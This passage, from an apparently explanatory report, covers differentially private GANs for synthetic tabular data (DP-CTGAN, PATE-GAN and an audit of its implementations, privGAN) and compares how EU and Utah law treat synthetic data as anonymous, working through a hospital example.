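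The public and private images came from the same collection, which makes the task easier than it would be for a hospital with no similar public scans. In a harder test, a generator trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced photographs of house numbers well enough that a classifier trained on the reproductions reached 93% accuracy, compared with 96% for one trained on the real photographs. But that test involved no noise, so it shows only that the inversion step can work on images unlike those the generator was trained on.

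### CTGAN with and without noise

Adding noise to the discriminator isn't enough for CTGAN, because other steps also use the real table. Zuo and colleagues changed each of them in a version called DP-CTGAN:

- **Column preparation.** CTGAN fits bell curves to the real values. DP-CTGAN divides each column's range into equal bins instead.
- **Choice of rows.** CTGAN picks rows with uncommon values more often, which would complicate the accounting. DP-CTGAN draws real rows at random and takes from each one the value that a synthetic row has to match.
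- **Discriminator loss.** One term of CTGAN's loss, which keeps training stable, mixes information from several real records. DP-CTGAN calculates it separately for each record so that clipping can limit each person's influence.

Zuo and colleagues assume that the lowest and highest values of each column are public. In the hospital's table, a longest stay of 200 days would expose the 97-year-old, so the hospital would have to choose a range without looking at the data, such as 0 to 365 days. The generator is also trained to match requested values. If those values come from real rows during the generator's updates, the updates use real data without noise, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover them.

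The table gives the balanced accuracy of classifiers trained on each kind of data and tested on real records. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5. "Noise off" means DP-CTGAN without the noise.

| Dataset | Records | Real data | CTGAN | Noise off | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.818 | 0.718 | 0.784 | 0.734 | 0.681 |
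| Bank customers who may leave | 10,000 | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.562 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.596 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.528 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 0.658 | 0.609 | 0.673 | 0.613 | 0.554 |
| German borrowers | 1,000 | 0.686 | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Borrowers in financial distress | 150,000 | 0.594 | 0.628 | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.541 |
| Average | | 0.679 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.555 |

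Without noise, DP-CTGAN did slightly better on average than the original CTGAN, so the loss in performance comes from the noise rather than the other changes. At ε = 10 the classifiers kept about four-fifths of CTGAN's advantage over guessing, and at ε = 1 they kept less than half. Even ordinary CTGAN produced useless output on the dataset closest in size to the hospital's, which covers 1,000 German borrowers, so that dataset can't show how much privacy would reduce performance at that size.

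Zuo and colleagues' attack can't show whether DP-CTGAN's noise reduces leakage, because the attack did no better than guessing even against ordinary CTGAN. Its accuracy was 41% to 51% against CTGAN and 49% to 53% against DP-CTGAN at ε = 1. The case for DP-CTGAN rests on its differential privacy guarantee, which at ε = 1 would limit any attack on this test to 73% accuracy.

Noise did much more damage to TVAE, CTGAN's VAE counterpart. Both of TVAE's networks learn directly from real rows, so both need noise, whereas a GAN needs it only in the discriminator. At ε = 5 and ε = 10, TVAE's output for most datasets contained almost no records from the rarer class, and classifiers trained on it did no better than guessing.

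### PATE-GAN

Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar introduced another way of training a private GAN in *PATE-GAN* (2019). It adapts Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method for training classifiers, and puts the noise on votes instead of gradients. Training repeats these steps:

1. The data holder has divided the real table into separate parts, with one "teacher" discriminator for each part. Each teacher learns, without noise, to tell its own real rows from synthetic ones.
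2. The generator produces a batch of new rows, and every teacher votes "real" or "fake" on each of them.
3. The software adds random noise to the two vote counts for each row and labels the row with the larger total.
4. A "student" discriminator learns from the synthetic rows and their noisy labels.
5. The generator learns to fool the student.

Pilgram and colleagues explain that the student is needed because a vote count gives the generator no gradient to follow. Neither the student nor the generator receives real rows, and they learn about the real data only through the noisy labels.

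Each patient's row goes to only one teacher, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote on any synthetic row. Suppose the hospital trains ten teachers on 100 patients each, and nine of them vote "real". With noise of average size 2 on each count, the label is "fake" 2.7% of the time. If one of those nine teachers voted "real" only because of the 97-year-old's row, removing the row makes the vote eight to two, and the label is "fake" 6.2% of the time. That is 2.3 times as often, within the factor of 2.7 that ε = 1 allows.

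That epsilon covers only one label. In the published design, the student learns from five batches of 64 rows for each generator update, which takes 320 labels. If the epsilons simply added up, training would use up the privacy budget almost at once. PATE-GAN's accountant counts a much smaller privacy loss when the teachers agree by a wide margin. If 100 teachers vote 90 to 10, the same noise would reverse the result less than once in a quadrillion times, and changing one vote would make practically no difference.

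Wide margins in the teachers' votes require many teachers, and each teacher needs enough records to learn from. Jordon and colleagues got their best results with one teacher for every 1,000 records. At that ratio the hospital would have only one teacher, so there would be no other votes to hide a patient's influence. The method suits a national registry much better than a small clinic.

Jordon and colleagues reported that PATE-GAN consistently produced more useful data than the best existing method with the same privacy guarantee. Later researchers could not reproduce this result.

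### An audit of six programs

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by its own developers. They tested the code as released and found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. All six programs leaked more than their stated epsilon allows.

The audit rearranges the limit that differential privacy sets on membership attacks, so that an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) give a lower limit on epsilon:

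$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

An attack that identifies 80% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members would therefore prove that epsilon is at least 2.8. If the software reports an epsilon of 1, that figure is wrong. Ganev and colleagues used cautious estimates of the two rates to allow for chance.

They ran Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso's linkage attack on the medical records of 858 people screened for cervical cancer, using small trial attacks to choose an isolated person as the target. They also built an artificial worst case, a table with four identical rows and a target that differed from them in every column. Each test of one program used 2,000 generators. All six programs were set to ε = 1, but both attacks showed a much higher epsilon for each. With this number of trials, even a perfect attack could not have proved an epsilon above about 4.7,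 so the true values may be higher still.

| Program | Developer | Faults include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original (2019) | PATE-GAN's developers | One discriminator uses all the data, with no teachers and no accounting |
| updated (2021) | PATE-GAN's developers | Every teacher gets the same part of the data, and the noise is too small |
| synthcity | Some of PATE-GAN's developers | Every teacher eventually gets all the data, and the accounting understates epsilon |
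| turing | Alan Turing Institute | One discriminator uses all the data, with no teachers and no accounting |
| borealis | Borealis AI | The code reads column ranges from the real data, and the accounting is wrong |
| smartnoise | OpenDP | The accounting is wrong |

Some of the faults were tiny. The original program used `^` instead of `**`, Python's exponentiation operator, and so computed the noise incorrectly. In the updated program, an indexing mistake gave every teacher the last teacher's rows and left the rest of the table unused.

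The results for borealis and smartnoise are the most troubling, because both divide the data correctly. Their accounting error makes them overstate epsilon, which should end training early and reduce leakage. Ganev and colleagues suggest that PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis, which differs from that of PATE, may be at fault. For example, PATE-GAN omits a condition that PATE requires before applying the discount for agreement, and publishes the exact final epsilon even though that number depends on the private data. Ganev and colleagues leave open whether these differences explain the leak.

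The published usefulness of the synthetic data also depended on a leak. On average, the six programs lost 25% to 77% of the original paper's advantage over guessing. The original program lost 25% when Ganev and colleagues withheld the exact number of real records in each class, and only 3% when they supplied it. The effect was largest on a dataset of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data had an AUC of 0.50 for detecting fraud without the counts and 0.876 with them, almost the same as the 0.874 in the paper. A program could estimate the counts privately by adding noise, but that would use some of its privacy budget.

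Ganev and colleagues reported the bugs to the developers in June 2024, and nobody had fixed any by February 2025. At the time, synthcity and smartnoise each had more than 4,500 downloads a month. The bugs could explain the benchmark in which an attack on PATE-GAN at ε = 1 identified about ten times as many members as the guarantee allows, although chance may account for some of the excess.

An audit like this can prove that a program violates its claimed privacy guarantee, but not that it meets it. Ganev and colleagues had to inspect the code to find errors that no buyer would notice from the synthetic data, and they needed thousands of training runs to measure the leakage. A hospital that buys software with differential privacy needs evidence that someone competent has inspected the code and measured the leakage.

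### privGAN

Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, took a different approach, which avoids noise altogether. They divide the training data into N parts and train a separate GAN on each. An additional network, the privacy discriminator, tries to tell which generator made a given synthetic record, and the generators learn to fool it. The complete objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} V(D_i, G_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\right]$$

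where V is the ordinary GAN objective, D_p^i is the probability that the privacy discriminator assigns to generator i, and λ sets the weight of the privacy term. The discriminators push the total up and the generators push it down.

Suppose the hospital splits its patients into two halves and the 97-year-old is in the first. If the first generator starts to produce 97-year-olds with 200-day stays, the privacy discriminator can recognise its output, and the loss pushes the generator away from such rows. The loss does not penalise patterns that occur in both halves, such as older patients taking blood thinners. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that training with a given λ is equivalent to fitting each generator to its own part of the data while keeping the generators within a certain average distance of each other. If every part had exactly the population's distribution, the result would be the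 same as for an ordinary GAN.

The limit applies to an average over all the output, which one person's row barely affects. If the first generator produced the 97-year-old once in 1,000 draws and the two generators otherwise matched, the distance between them would be about 0.05% of its largest possible value. An attacker who knew what to look for could still find that row. The method also doesn't limit the effect of a single record on a discriminator, since it neither clips gradients nor adds noise.

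Mukherjee and colleagues report that privGAN resisted several attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. They tested it against LOGAN's discriminator attack and the Monte Carlo attack on sets of records. They also measured the total variation distance between the distributions of the discriminator's scores for members and non-members. When half the candidates are members, that distance is the largest possible advantage of any attack that uses only the score. This distance is a better test than any single attack, but it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the synthetic data with shadow models. Mukherjee and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work, so privGAN is an empirical defence, like the very small noise in GAN-Leaks.

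### What differential privacy leaves uncovered

Even correct software with a small epsilon protects only against what the definition of differential privacy covers. It doesn't hide patterns that hold across many patients, such as a blood thinner that nearly all older patients take. Whether to publish such a pattern is a separate decision for the hospital.

Zuo and colleagues' definition, like most, compares tables that differ by one record. A patient with three admissions may have three rows, and removing each one allows another factor of e^ε. An epsilon of 1 per row therefore becomes 3 per patient, and the factor rises from 2.7 to 20. Akbar and colleagues cut brain scans into about 75 slices per patient, so an epsilon of 1 per slice becomes 75 per patient, and the factor has 33 digits. The autism study in which Chen, Cheung and colleagues tested their method has the same problem, because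 its 2.7 million records are facial measurements taken from videos of children, and one video yields many records of the same child.

Clipping the combined gradient of all of a patient's records extends the privacy guarantee to the whole patient. However, the useful signal shrinks because it comes from a few hundred patients rather than tens of thousands of slices, while the noise stays the same.

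Repeated training also weakens the privacy guarantee. GANs are unstable when trained with noise, so people often retrain them until a run succeeds. If the hospital trains ten GANs at ε = 1 and publishes the best, the simplest accounting gives a total ε of 10. Comparing the GANs with the real table to choose the best one also leaks information, which the guarantee covers only if the hospital adds noise to the comparison and includes its ε in the total.

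## European and Utah law on when synthetic data is anonymous

A hospital that publishes a synthetic table needs to know whether the law still treats the table as data about its patients. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so if the table is anonymous, anyone can copy it or combine it with other data without having to follow the GDPR. If it isn't, the hospital has published health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other kinds. In Utah, by contrast, a 2024 statute classes synthetic data as non-personal.

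### Means reasonably likely to be used

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, one of the regulation's explanatory paragraphs, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use a method that could identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. According to the EU's Court of Justice, a method doesn't count if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in reality, for example because identifying the person would take disproportionate effort or be illegal.

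Identifying someone doesn't require a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently.

### What "irreversible" means in law

Many companies still cite the standard set by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) defines anonymisation as processing personal data "in order to irreversibly prevent identification", with a result as permanent as erasure. The loss of identifiability must be irreversible. A GAN doesn't meet this standard merely because nobody can run its generator backwards, since an attacker can identify a patient without doing so.

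The Working Party tested for identifiability in three ways. Singling out means isolating the records that identify a person. Linkability means connecting two records about the same person or group, within one database or across two. Inference means deducing one attribute from others "with significant probability".

A GAN often does well on the first two tests because most of the rows it generates belong to no real patient. The third test is too broad to be useful because it also counts deductions from general patterns, such as guessing that an older patient takes a blood thinner because most do. If the test is taken literally, almost any table useful for research would fail it.

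The Working Party also considered records of individual events personal for everyone as long as the data holder kept the raw data, and it considered the results of differential privacy personal for the same reason. A hospital has to keep its patients' records, so on this view no amount of noise would make its results anonymous. Yet the Working Party also accepted that every technique leaves some risk and told data holders to reassess that risk regularly, which is hard to reconcile with the word "irreversible".

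### When an AI model is anonymous

In response to a 2024 question from the Irish data protection authority, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that an AI model trained on personal data can itself fall within the definition of personal data. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce it, so authorities have to assess each model separately.

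The EDPB set two conditions for a model to be anonymous. The likelihood that anyone could extract training subjects' personal data from the model itself, including by statistical deduction, must be insignificant. So must the likelihood that anyone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, not just on average.

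The EDPB lists membership inference, attribute inference, verbatim reproduction of training data, model inversion and reconstruction as attacks that a developer might test. It warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities can also consider how the developer limited overfitting, whether it used differential privacy, and how the amount of training data compares with the number of parameters. They can expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

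The opinion concerns models, not published samples. But a synthetic table is in effect a set of answers to queries the hospital ran itself, so the second condition is a natural guide for the table too.

### A court judgment and new guidelines

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled that the same data can be personal for one party and not for another. In that case, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular after the bank collapsed. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte under pseudonyms. Several of these people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their comments.

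According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person". It may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. But the Single Resolution Board's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were then. The Court decided the case under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR has identical definitions, so the reasoning carries over.

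The EDPB's 2026 draft follows the judgment. The law firm Sidley, in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), notes that the final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026. The draft would change the 2014 position in several ways:

- **The likelihood of identification.** It has to be insignificant, but not zero.
- **The original data.** The holder can keep it and still produce anonymous data.
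- **Inference.** An inference counts against a release only if it is "specific and meaningful". It must concern one identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on the released data instead of general knowledge about the population.

To check whether an inference depends on someone's record, the EDPB suggests running the anonymisation process twice, once on the original table and once on a copy without that person's record. If the inference works equally well on both outputs, it comes from the population rather than from that person's record. The linkage attack and differential privacy both rely on this comparison. For a GAN, a single pair of runs proves little, because even two training runs on the same table can differ by chance.

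The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. In July 2026 the law firm SKW Schwarz reported that talks on these changes were continuing and that they "focus (or have focused)" on the concept of personal data. This wording leaves unclear whether a new definition was still under discussion. Unless lawmakers adopt one, the current definition applies, as the Court has interpreted it.

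### Utah's definition

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), in force since May 2024, added synthetic data to the state's consumer privacy act. The act defines synthetic data as data "generated by computer algorithms or statistical models" that "does not contain personal data", and counts it as deidentified data, which the act excludes from personal data.

Other data counts as deidentified only if nobody can reasonably link it to a person and the holder meets three conditions. The holder must take reasonable measures against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract to do the same. A separate clause also counts synthetic data as deidentified, apparently without these conditions.

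The statute doesn't require a company to test for membership or attribute inference, compare people in the training data with outsiders, or describe a possible attacker. Its only safeguard is that synthetic data must not contain personal data, and the definitions of the two terms are circular. Suppose a GAN outputs a near copy of a patient's row. The definitions allow the row to be classified either way. If it is personal data, the table isn't synthetic data, so the exclusion for synthetic data doesn't apply and the row stays personal. If it isn't personal data, the table is synthetic, so the exclusion applies and the row stays non-personal.

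A court could avoid this circularity by first applying the act's basic test for personal data, which is whether anyone could reasonably link the row to an identifiable person. Even then, Utah's test is narrower than Europe's, because it treats a person as identifiable only if someone can "readily" identify them. Some lawyers read the statute as excluding all synthetic data from personal data. The law firm Orrick, in *Utah AI Laws Require Consumer-Facing Disclosures Starting May 1* (2024), summarises it as "Synthetic data is not personal data." Zhao and colleagues describe such US laws as covering data without direct identifiers, but Utah's wording does not mention identifiers.

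### A GAN trained on 3,000 patients

Suppose the hospital trains an ordinary GAN, without differential privacy, on 3,000 patients who all have the same disease, and publishes 3,000 synthetic rows.

Under the European draft, the hospital must first consider who might use the table. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that keeps a table under strong security. The institute can argue that its patients' friends and relatives, who know enough to recognise them, are very unlikely to see it. A hospital that publishes its table can't make this argument, because neighbours, employers and journalists can all download it. It also can't rely on their lack of interest, since the EDPB warns against using lack of motivation as a factor. Keeping a table away from certain people also doesn't stop others from using information about those people. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* makes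 this point about genomic data, where a relative's DNA can help to identify someone.

Most of the 3,000 patients are probably safe, judging by Chen and colleagues' attacks on the output of medical GANs trained on similar numbers of records. But anonymisation has to work for every patient. If it fails for one patient, and the hospital doesn't separate that patient's data from the rest, the EDPB would treat the whole table as containing personal data.

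Unusual patients are the ones at risk. Suppose the hospital's GAN exposes a patient with a very long stay about as badly as CTGAN exposed three of Stadler and colleagues' outliers. An attacker starting from even odds would then be right 85% of the time, with equal false positive and false negative rates. An employer who already thought it 50% likely that the patient was in the table would become 85% sure. A stranger who knew only that the table covered 3,000 of the district's 100,000 people would go from 3% to about 15%.

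The EDPB requires only "sufficiently high confidence in the circumstances at hand" to treat someone differently, not certainty. The employer would have that confidence, but the stranger probably wouldn't. The EDPB would disregard an attack that guessed one person's salary correctly if the attacker couldn't tell which person's salary had been guessed correctly. That exception doesn't help the hospital, because an attacker who starts with a named target knows whom the answer concerns. The computing cost wouldn't help much either, because the EDPB considers most known techniques affordable, although finding the necessary background data can be harder.

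The table compares how the two laws would treat three things that someone might learn from the release.

| What someone could learn | European draft | Utah statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all patients over 80 take a blood thinner | Not personal data, because it doesn't depend on any one patient | Not personal data |
| The 97-year-old's row, almost unchanged | Personal data if someone is reasonably likely to recognise the patient | Unclear, because the definitions are circular |
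| That a particular patient was in the training data | Personal data if an attack can show it with enough confidence | No explicit rule |

In Europe, the hospital could not safely call this table anonymous without evidence that its most unusual patients can't be identified, and an ordinary GAN provides none. Training with differential privacy at a small epsilon per patient would give the hospital a much better argument. Sharing the table only with a research institute that can't identify anyone might also work, provided the institute is unlikely to pass it on to someone who can.

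In Utah, a company with the same table could argue, without having to test it first, that the table contained no personal data. But a hospital may not be able to use the Utah act, which is about consumer data, because federal health-privacy law (HIPAA) covers most patient records. The comparison is more realistic for a business such as a fitness app.

### Should synthetic data be a legal category?

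The best argument for Utah's approach is that an organisation knows the rule before it spends money. Akin, in *Utah Updates Consumer Privacy and Protection Acts with AI-Focused Provisions* (2024), notes that companies can broadly use data that the act hadn't previously excluded. DataGuidance, a legal information service, presents Utah's definition as one of several clarifications that help businesses use AI. In Europe, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it and can change as attacks improve, even though a hospital can't recall a table that thousands of people have downloaded. Mistakes can also be expensive. Hennis, in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (2026), reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous.

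Researchers would benefit too. In *Pioneering new paths*, a review of generative models in neurology, Seiler and Ritter (2024) write that synthetic data "allows bypassing these legal frameworks" (the GDPR and HIPAA) and makes it easier to collaborate across borders. A small hospital that can't afford hundreds of training runs to test its GAN might otherwise share nothing, or share the real records under a contract, which would expose patients more. In *Context Is Not a Loophole*, digidata defends Europe's holder-by-holder approach with a similar argument, that organisations will continue to process personal data under more opaque arrangements if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive.

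The main objection is that the way data was made doesn't determine how much it reveals. A generator that only replays stored patient records is still a computer algorithm. Seiler and Ritter, like vendors, rely on the premise that synthetic data "does not correspond to a real patient", yet they list privacy risks among the field's unsolved problems. Treating all synthetic data the same in law also weakens the incentive to use differential privacy, because a company gains no legal benefit from accepting less useful data. People with unusual records are the most likely to be harmed, and they have no practical way of finding out that a table exposes them.

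Companies also have less legal certainty than it seems, because a company whose GAN copies a customer's row can't be sure how a court would resolve the circular definition.

Lawmakers could keep much of the certainty by tying the exemption to a procedure instead of a type of output. For example, they could exempt any table whose producer used differential privacy with a stated epsilon per person and had an outsider audit the software. A hospital would then know in advance what it had to do, without having to attack its own table for every patient. The data would be less useful, at least for now, as with DP-CTGAN.
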